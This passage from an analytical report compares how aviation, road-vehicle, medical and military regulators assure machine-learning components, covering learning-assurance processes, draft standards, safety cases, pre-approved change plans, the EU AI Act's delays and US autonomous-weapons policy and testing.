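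A human check can also reduce one risk while increasing another. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to approve every shot. That protected friendly aircraft, but missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the delay would have done.

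## Approval rules in aviation, road vehicles and medicine

Sectors differ in who must accept the evidence for a dangerous product before it goes on sale. An aviation authority examines an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. An American carmaker certifies its own cars, and the regulator intervenes if a defect appears. The maker of a medical device usually needs permission to sell it, and in the United States can now get permission for some later changes at the same time. These arrangements predate machine learning and largely determine each sector's requirements for learned components.

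### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from the needs of the aircraft to the requirements for each part and then to the code. The right side runs up from tests of each part to tests of the whole aircraft, and each test checks the requirements at the same height on the left. A neural network leaves a gap at the bottom of the V because nobody can match its parameters to requirements.

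Aviation regulators want developers to fill this gap with learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition of it as planned and systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The component must also reach a stated level of performance, cope with inputs that were not in its training data, and be robust. This work forms a second V, and the two Vs together make a W. The runway detector that Dario and colleagues used to study monitors was only a research system, but it can illustrate the steps.

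Engineers first write requirements for the detector's accuracy, such as how far its estimate of the runway's position may be from the truth at each distance. The requirements apply to a "machine learning constituent", which SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) defines as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. The constituent therefore includes code that crops or brightens the camera image, which makes sense because an error in that code could make the detector miss the runway, just as an error in the network could. The engineers also define the operating domain, which guides how they select, collect and prepare the data, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

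The next step is data management, in which the developers set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the images, check the images against them, and keep the training images separate from those for the final test. Labels need particular care because the examples take the place of a written specification. If a taxiway is labelled as a runway throughout the collection, the network will learn the mistake, and the final test won't reveal it because the test images have the same wrong label.

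The developers then build, train and tune the model. EASA prefers them to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model it produces. A developer who wants credit for the training process itself must qualify the training software and hardware, which would be difficult for large programs not written to aviation standards.

The developers verify that model by testing it on independent data that reflect operating conditions, disturbing the inputs, and estimating how much worse it may do on new data. They must also validate the requirements, because a detector can meet every accuracy target and still be useless if it reports the runway too late for the pilot to act.

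In the second V, engineers convert the trained model into a form that can run on an aircraft. From this point, the existing standards for software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254) apply unchanged. An aircraft computer has much less memory and power than the machines used for training, so engineers may have to store the parameters with fewer digits or rewrite the network in another programming language.

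They then have to check that these changes preserved the model's behaviour. Suppose the original network gives the real runway a score of 0.504 and a parallel road 0.496. If the aircraft computer keeps only two decimal places, both scores become 0.50, and the detector may choose the road. Engineers can run the same images through both versions and compare the answers. By the 3/n rule, three million matching answers would show that the versions disagree on fewer than one image in a million, for that mix of images. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers can do this check only after they have integrated the model into the larger system, not on the software or hardware alone. If the manufacturer later changes the computer, EASA expects an analysis of which evidence the developers must produce again.

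Finally, engineers test the complete system against its original requirements. The W-shaped process only partly closes the gap in the V-shaped one, because its records do not show why any parameter has its value. Confidence in the network still depends heavily on how well the test data represent real flights.

### The draft joint standard

Manufacturers want one process that every authority accepts. DO-178C provides this for ordinary software because an international committee wrote it and both the American and European regulators recognise it. In 2019, EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, formed a joint committee to develop a similar process for machine learning. The committee's *Statement of Concerns*, which SAE International issued as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared the existing standards with the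 way developers build learned components and found that the existing methods were not enough by themselves.

The new standard, to be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is behind schedule. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, although the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. The committee had planned to publish worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now expects them in June 2027. The first developers to use the standard may therefore not have them.

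The draft applies only to models that were trained on labelled examples and whose parameters stay fixed in service. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers also cannot use the standard for components that the hazard analysis places at assurance level A or B, the two highest levels. The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue.

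AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by a group that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, had already concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn in service.

Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the committee could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B. Aviation's targets for failure rates suggest why level C was easier. Level C applies when a system failure would have "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, and aviation guidance allows such a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the 3/n rule, testers could support that figure with 300,000 failure-free hours, which a large simulation might provide. Level B corresponds to about 10⁻⁷ per hour and would need 30 million hours, while level A corresponds to 10⁻⁹ and would need three billion. These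 targets apply to systems and not to software, so the committee did not derive its limit from them. But they show that below level B, extensive testing can make up for some of what the W leaves unexplained.

Using a conventional monitor built to a higher level to check the network might get around the limit. AVSI concluded that such designs could keep a system safe if the monitor detected and stopped bad behaviour quickly enough. However, EASA does not lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system.

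The committee's slides state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted number of errors. So a detector allowed to miss one runway in 1,000 is "correct" even when it misses one. The designers of the surrounding system have to plan for that miss. If they rely on the pilot to notice it, the first edition will be little help because it leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report.

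### Europe writes the rules first

EASA published a plan for AI in 2020 and has since issued guidance in stages, before most manufacturers had systems to submit. The first paper, in December 2021, covered systems that assist people. In March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* added systems that share work with people. EASA released a proposed third issue in June 2026 and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and facts), and advanced automation.

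EASA currently sorts systems by how much authority they have. A level 0 system only gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human involvement. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A network that advises a pilot has little authority, but its failure could still be serious if the pilot has no other source of that information.

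The concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are only now following. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could apply across aviation. Developers would have to assess the risks before seeking approval, define the operating domain, and show that their data represent that domain. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and forbids learning during operation. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. They would also have to define performance indicators and monitor for deviations in service.

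Comments closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields, such as aircraft design or airports. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the date for that proposal, but Ryan still described it as forthcoming.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the framework is too permissive. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers black-box systems unsuitable for these uses. The demand for equal standards is reasonable, since AI systems should not be accepted on less evidence than other systems. A complete ban on operational authority for AI is harder to defend, because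 people sometimes have too little time to decide, as in collision avoidance. Ruling out black-box systems would exclude most camera-based systems, regardless of their test results.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 systems before 2035. If so, the proposed third issue offers guidance for level 3 about a decade before anyone is likely to need most of it. This gives manufacturers time to design for the requirements, but EASA also risks writing detailed rules for technology that will have changed by then.

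### The United States starts with an application

The FAA began later, around 2022, and chose to learn from real projects. It tells manufacturers to use the existing rules wherever they work. Where they do not, the agency and the manufacturer use an issue paper to record the question about the particular project and the agreed way to answer it. The FAA wants to begin with functions that can do little harm and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

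The best documented case is a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics maker. It suggests the best cruising altitude for an airliner. An existing algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins trained a small neural network to do it. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins and the FAA chose the function because a mistake would do little harm, and they assigned it level D.

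Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network, its intended use and its operating domain. The paper also covered the training data, how engineers had collected and prepared them, and the test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was a small part of a larger product.

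Bezzecchi and colleagues take this as proof that manufacturers can certify machine learning under existing processes. Their conclusion calls for some caution because Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins. Agreement on a method also doesn't show that the system is safe in service. More importantly, the task avoids the hardest problem, which is checking a network when no algorithm can supply the right answer, as with a camera image of a runway in fog. Here the network replaces an algorithm, so engineers can presumably run that algorithm to find the right answer for any flight. They could compare three million suggestions and know that serious disagreements occur less than once in a million for that mix of flights.

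The case shows that a regulator and a manufacturer can agree on new kinds of evidence without waiting for new rules, but the next applicant may have to negotiate again. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the agencies to publish more detailed issue papers for common uses, so that other applicants know what to expect.

In practice the two approaches overlap. EASA also handles early applications case by case, through special conditions based on its guidance. Both agencies start with frozen models and with functions whose failure would not be catastrophic.

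### The process and the finished product

The FAA's main objection to the draft joint standard is that it focuses mostly on how developers build a model and too little on the model itself. In meetings with industry, the agency has set out six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. The table illustrates them with made-up questions about the cruise-level adviser.

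| Characteristic | Question about the cruise-level adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its suggestions match those in the data? |
| Behaviour | What does it suggest inside its operating domain, and what outside? |
| Expected error | How far off will it be on new flights? |
| Level of confidence | How sure can engineers be of its output? |
| Sensitivity | Can a one-knot change in wind move the suggestion by thousands of feet? |
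| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid weight, temperature and wind? |

The agency judges ordinary software mainly by its development process, so this demand is notable, but it is justified. A network trained on well-managed data may still have learned a shortcut, so a careful process is weaker evidence of a sound result than it is for ordinary code.

The objection is only partly right, though, because measurements of the finished model hold only for conditions like those in the test data. The FAA therefore still needs to know where the data came from. One of its own six characteristics, data completeness, describes the data rather than the model. Applicants will need evidence about both the data and the model, and the dispute is about how much of each.

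EASA has different concerns about the draft. It needs the standard in time to support its own rules, and it wants the final text to keep covering air traffic control as well as aircraft. If the two agencies set different requirements, manufacturers may have to do much of the work twice, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep machine learning out of aircraft. The agencies have promised to cooperate. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that their leaders will regularly review progress on approval routes and flight-deck automation.

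### Safety cases for road vehicles

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the road-safety regulator does not approve new models before sale. Most of these standards don't cover how a learned component should perform, so much of the detailed guidance comes from voluntary standards, which rely on the safety case. Some states, including California, also require a permit for driverless operation.

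UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Under the standard, the manufacturer makes claims about safety, supports them with arguments, and backs the arguments with evidence. A claim that a car will not hit pedestrians at dusk might rest on three others: that the detector finds nearly all of them, that the radar finds most of those the detector misses, and that the car drives slowly enough to stop. Each of these needs its own evidence, and if the second claim assumes that the two sensors fail independently, the manufacturer must also justify that assumption.

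The standard gives long lists of hazards and mistakes that a safety case must address, and requires an independent assessor to examine the case. It does not set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road. If a safety case assumes that the car always waits for stopped school buses, one illegal pass is evidence against it, even without a collision. An indicator that tracked such passes would have revealed Waymo's school-bus fault, which its crash statistics did not.

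AMLAS, a method from the University of York published in 2021, does the same for a single learned component. Developers work through six stages: they define the component's role in the safety of the system, write its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and deploy it. For each stage, AMLAS supplies an argument pattern that developers complete with their own evidence. The SMIRK team used it to write their safety case. The stages closely resemble those of the W, and the committee behind the aviation standard studied both AMLAS and UL 4600.

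With a list of objectives, developers can record that they tested the model and met the target. The main difference with an argument is that they must also explain awkward results, such as SMIRK's 16 percent miss rate for pedestrians cut off by the edge of the frame. They would have to argue, for example, that the camera will see the whole person in time for the car to stop.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects AI safety to the car industry's existing standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by systems in which nothing has broken. A detector's failure to recognize a pedestrian in unusual clothing falls mostly under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to derive safety requirements for AI, choose data, build the safety argument and monitor the system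 in use. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that the International Organization for Standardization can issue sooner than a full standard but must review after a few years.

A well-known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those responsible assumed that an aircraft with a long record of flying must be safe. Defenders of safety cases reply that fixed tests are flawed too, because a manufacturer can tune a car to pass them. The independent assessor in UL 4600 partly addresses the writers' conflict of interest, but only if the assessor can reject the case. The standard is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power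 to keep a car off the road.

Countries that approve vehicles before sale could provide that power. A United Nations regulation already covers cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. A proposed regulation for automated driving in general would require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. Governments have six months to object after they are notified of a new regulation, so even if the vote passed, no car could have been approved under it by early December. A parallel version is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

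### Medical changes approved in advance

A network that reads X-rays may need frequent updates because hospitals buy new scanners and see different patients. Under the usual American rules, a manufacturer has to apply again whenever a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company might leave a known weakness uncorrected to avoid another review.

At the end of 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer can submit with its original application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer may later make the changes in the plan without seeking authorisation again. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024.

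The plan must describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will make and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. For the COVID-19 network, a manufacturer might propose retraining the model every year on images from new hospitals. It could promise to test each version on 5,000 previously unused images, and to release it only if it finds at least 90 percent of cases overall and at least 85 percent at every hospital. A version that finds 93 percent overall but only 70 percent at one hospital would fail, and the old version would stay in use. The manufacturer could not use the plan to start detecting lung cancer, because that would give the device a new purpose.

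The condition for each hospital matters, because an average could hide a shortcut like the metal letter. The condition that the images are new matters too. Suppose a version that is really no better than the old one has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

This assumes that the results are independent. They would not quite be if every version were tested on the same images, but repeated attempts still make a lucky pass much more likely. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires new images each time.

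The approach works best for foreseeable changes. The FDA judges the tests before seeing the new model, so the tests may miss a kind of error that nobody thought of when writing the plan. A narrow plan with demanding tests is therefore much easier to justify than a general permission to improve the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets common requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI in robot-assisted surgery and in the safety systems of critical infrastructure as examples. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs. They must give users clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also have a quality management system,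 monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents.

These duties were to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. But the technical standards on how to comply were not ready, and the EU postponed the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, also set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, depend on the kind of system.

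| System | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for critical infrastructure | Directly | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Directly, alongside the product rules | August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Through new machinery rules | By August 2, 2028 |
| AI in aircraft and road vehicles | Through each sector's own rules | As each sector adopts them |

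The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, which determines whether the AI in many products is high-risk. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with an automatic brake. Components meant only for convenience, user assistance or better performance do not qualify, so an adviser like the one from Collins might be excluded if its maker intended it only to save fuel. A hazard analysis of what happens when a component fails is a better guide to danger than the component's stated purpose.

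Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to aircraft. The European Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, and EASA's 2025 proposal is the first step. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus extends this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law and leaves the existing authorities in charge. The Omnibus also moves machinery to a similar arrangement, because applying both the AI Act and the machinery rules to one machine might have led to overlaps.

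Where both the Act and product rules apply to a product, the Commission may now set aside requirements of the Act that the product rules already cover equally well. This partly provides the harmonisation that the National Academies asked for. The delay also gives companies more time to prepare, but neither change resolves Levy and Perl's complaint that the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

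### How the sectors compare

The table sets out the main differences, using the American rules for medical devices.

| Sector | Evidence before approval | Monitoring afterwards | Permission to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The authority reviews the requirements, data, tests and installed component | Incident reports; EASA's proposal adds performance indicators | The developer has to assure each new version |
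| Road vehicles | US makers certify their own cars; the UN draft adds an audit, a safety case and tests | Crash reports and recalls | US makers need none; elsewhere the authority must approve changes that affect the approval |
| Medical devices | The FDA usually reviews test results and intended use | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The FDA can approve planned changes in advance |

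Aviation regulators require the most before approval, which suits a sector where one failure can kill hundreds of people and an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. These requirements also make corrections slow. If engineers find that a detector performs poorly at dusk, they can retrain it in days, but the new version then has to go through the W-shaped assurance process again.

American road vehicles are at the other extreme. A company can send new software to every car without prior approval, so it can correct a fault quickly. But Waymo's recall shows the risk in this freedom, since some of the reported school-bus incidents happened after the company said every car had the corrected software. Road vehicles are easier to monitor, because a large fleet produces millions of miles of evidence and companies must report crashes. In medicine a gradual loss of accuracy is harder to see. If a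 network misses a tumour, the doctor may not find out for months, and perhaps nobody will connect the delayed diagnosis with the software.

The medical plan for future changes is the idea most worth borrowing. A carmaker could agree in advance that every new version must wait correctly for a stopped bus in several thousand simulated and staged encounters before release. An aviation authority could accept a similar plan for a level D adviser, where a reference algorithm makes each new version easy to check. Such a plan would be much riskier for a runway detector, because the agreed test might leave out the conditions in which the new version fails.

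## Testing and human judgment in national military policy

Weapons usually have no outside regulator like the authorities that certify airliners. A defence ministry writes the requirements, pays for the development, approves the weapon and then uses it, so its internal rules have to take the place of outside certification.

Civil law on AI mostly does not cover the military. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems made or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is the responsibility of the member states and international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if a company sells the same person-detecting network to an army and a railway, the Act can still apply to the railway's version.

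The United States has published unusually detailed rules in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced the original 2012 version. The directive binds the armed services and the department's agencies, which pass its requirements on to manufacturers through contracts. The deputy secretary of defense issued it, and the department can rewrite it without congressional approval.

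### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, either one by one or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks but not all tanks of a certain model. By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in its semi-automatic mode and autonomous in its automatic mode.

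The same hardware can therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is ordered to operate. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice.

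Just Security also describes a hypothetical attack in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby. If they do, software decides which tanks belonged to the original group, and the commander's selection no longer determines what the drones attack.

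### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that it had left the phrase flexible because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. For example, an operator defending a ship against twenty missiles has less time for judgment than one whose drone is searching for a parked truck.

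The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people take the phrase to mean that it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the earlier version did not require a "human in the loop" either and that the expression never appeared in department policy. Yet when CNN asked about the rules in 2026, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop. That may describe how the military has used its weapons, but a commander could also satisfy the text by setting the target type, area and time limit and then sending an autonomous weapon.

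The directive is much more definite about the engineering that is supposed to make judgment possible. Most of its demands have a civil counterpart.

| Engineering requirement | The directive's version |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Attacks stay within the time, area and conditions the commander intended |
| Safe fallback | If they cannot, the weapon ends the attack or asks an operator |
| Robustness | The weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures |
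| Explanation | The relevant staff can understand and audit the technology and its data |
| Human oversight | Displays show the system's status and how to switch functions on and off |
| Monitoring in use | Someone watches for changes in the environment, the data or the use |

The directive sets no figures for any of these, such as how many seconds an operator needs or how often a weapon may choose the wrong target. It could have required each programme to set and justify its own figures, since a single figure for a torpedo and a drone would make little sense. In the Patriot cases, crews trusted the software too readily, which can happen when people have formal authority to refuse a shot but little independent information.

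### Realistic testing

Every weapon the directive covers must go through verification and validation, and then two kinds of test. Developmental testing mainly checks whether the weapon performs as designed. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour from interactions between parts of the system.

The directive counts jamming, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. Including deliberate attacks, which SMIRK's developers could leave aside, makes the standard harder to meet and test results a less reliable guide to failures in use. If a weapon completes 300 realistic trials without attacking anything it shouldn't, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below 1 percent, which could still mean up to 100 wrong attacks in 10,000 uses. The rule also assumes that the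 trials resemble those uses, but an enemy who discovers a decoy that works will use it as often as possible, however rarely it appeared in the tests.

Testing has to continue after a weapon enters service. Under the directive, engineers describe a weapon by its operating states and the permitted changes between them. A drone might have states called search, track, attack and return. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in the permitted moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. This approach suits ordinary control software well but can miss changes in a learned component. Retraining the drone's vision network, for example, could change which vehicles cause it to move from search to track without altering any state or permitted move. The directive also requires tests that an update has not degraded critical safety features. For a learned component, this broader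 requirement matters more than the description of states.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* contains no evidence that officials used JASON's 2017 report, although the directive's demands resemble a response to JASON's warning that weak verification could keep neural networks out of lethal systems. The 2012 version already aimed to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, five years before JASON and the Royal Society published their reviews. The 2023 version's reference list contains only the department's own documents. JASON wrote its report for the department's research leadership, so officials may well have known about it.

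The 2023 directive adopts by name the department's AI ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended the principles in 2019, and the secretary of defense adopted them in February 2020.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The officials examine the design and test plans in the first review and the test results in the second. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

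Many weapons do not need this review.

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or mass attacks by equipment | No |
| Supervised, defending deployed drones or uncrewed vessels against equipment | No |
| Using only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming | No |
| Other autonomous weapons, such as a drone that finds and attacks tanks | Yes, twice |

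Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment. The exemptions for defence make sense because the weapon guards a known place, its targets are machines, and a person may be too slow. But Patriot fits this description in automatic mode, and its interceptor destroyed the American F-18 while the system was in that mode. Restricting a weapon to defence narrows its operating domain but does not make that domain safe for friendly aircraft.

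The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) adds that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch wants the department to limit these waivers and conduct its reviews openly.

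Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recounts months of questions about whether any weapon had gone through the process. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unwilling to share information. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy, but the department could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without revealing those weaknesses.

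Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision made the process clearer without adding major limits. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, and it added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review and a working group to support the reviewers. It also requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This requirement is hard to combine with rapid reprogramming, because an enemy may repaint its vehicles in a week and nobody has defined how much retraining counts as a substantial change. The reviewers could borrow an approach from American medical-device rules, which let regulators approve planned changes in advance.

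### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and another before fielding.

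The law prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons that are indiscriminate because nobody can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. These prohibitions concern the weapon itself, while other legal questions normally arise only when someone uses it. A commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

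A lawyer reviewing an ordinary bomb can rely on measurements of its accuracy and blast, and leave the choice of target to the commander. An autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself, so the lawyer needs to know how it will respond to scenes that no commander will see beforehand. Tests of a learned component cannot fully provide that information.

Even a well-measured error rate does not settle the question. Suppose a drone recognises a share d of the M military trucks in an area and wrongly attacks a share f of the C civilian trucks. The proportion of its attacks that hit civilian trucks is:

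C·f / (C·f + M·d)

Suppose the drone recognises 90 percent of military trucks and mistakes only one civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one. In an area with 50 military and 10,000 civilian trucks, it would attack 45 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so 18 percent of the trucks it attacked would be civilian. With only 5 military trucks present, the same network would produce a figure of 69 percent. A lawyer might therefore approve the drone for a front line with little civilian traffic and refuse it for a city, but that approval would depend on effective limits on where troops may send it.

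Shadows, damage and camouflage may also change both error rates, and retraining may change them again. A review of one version in one setting can quickly become outdated. The law sets no maximum error rate, so engineers cannot test a weapon against a legal limit. They can tell the lawyer how and in which conditions the weapon fails, and the lawyer has to decide whether commanders could use it lawfully with that information. The protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews.

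### Two reports from 2023

In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies committee found that the Air Force, despite its long experience testing aircraft and missiles, had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that contain AI. The committee wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, because both models and operating conditions change, and called for more research on deliberate attacks against learned components. It also asked the Air Force to put one senior leader in charge of AI testing.

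This study appeared after the directive, later the same year, so it could not have influenced the directive. The National Academies' 2025 report on civil systems does cite the study.

*Proceed with Caution* (2023), a British House of Lords committee's report on AI in weapon systems, concluded that the government had fallen short of its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, which it said policymaking required, and to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life. It also wanted Britain to lead international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and it criticised the Ministry of Defence's purchasing system as bureaucratic and short of expertise in software and data.

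In its February 2024 reply, the government repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that people would remain in control of its nuclear weapons. It declined to define fully autonomous weapons and argued that existing humanitarian law already prohibits the behaviour that worried the committee. Ministers were reasonably concerned that a definition could become the starting point for a treaty they did not want. But without a definition, a promise not to develop these weapons is hard to check. The Ministry of Defence has since issued JSP 936 (2024), internal rules on how its staff must govern, develop and assure AI.

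### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The American testing rules depend on having staff to carry them out. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them, and the directive gives it a large role in testing autonomous ones. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and claimed that the change would improve readiness and efficiency. By September staffing had risen to 45.

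The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. Before the staff cut, the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post, and afterwards it had nearly four for every civilian. It also closed its unit for emerging technologies, though new units for cyber and space grew.

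The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. Staff told the auditors that the services could use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests. In February 2026, the testing office was watching only 15 of about 110 projects on that route. Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing whichever route a weapon takes, but fewer independent people can now notice if a service breaks that rule. The auditors did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault.

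A second GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), examined the office that oversees the department's ethical principles for AI. The department had 378 reported uses of AI at the time, and those the auditors examined included automatic target recognition. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

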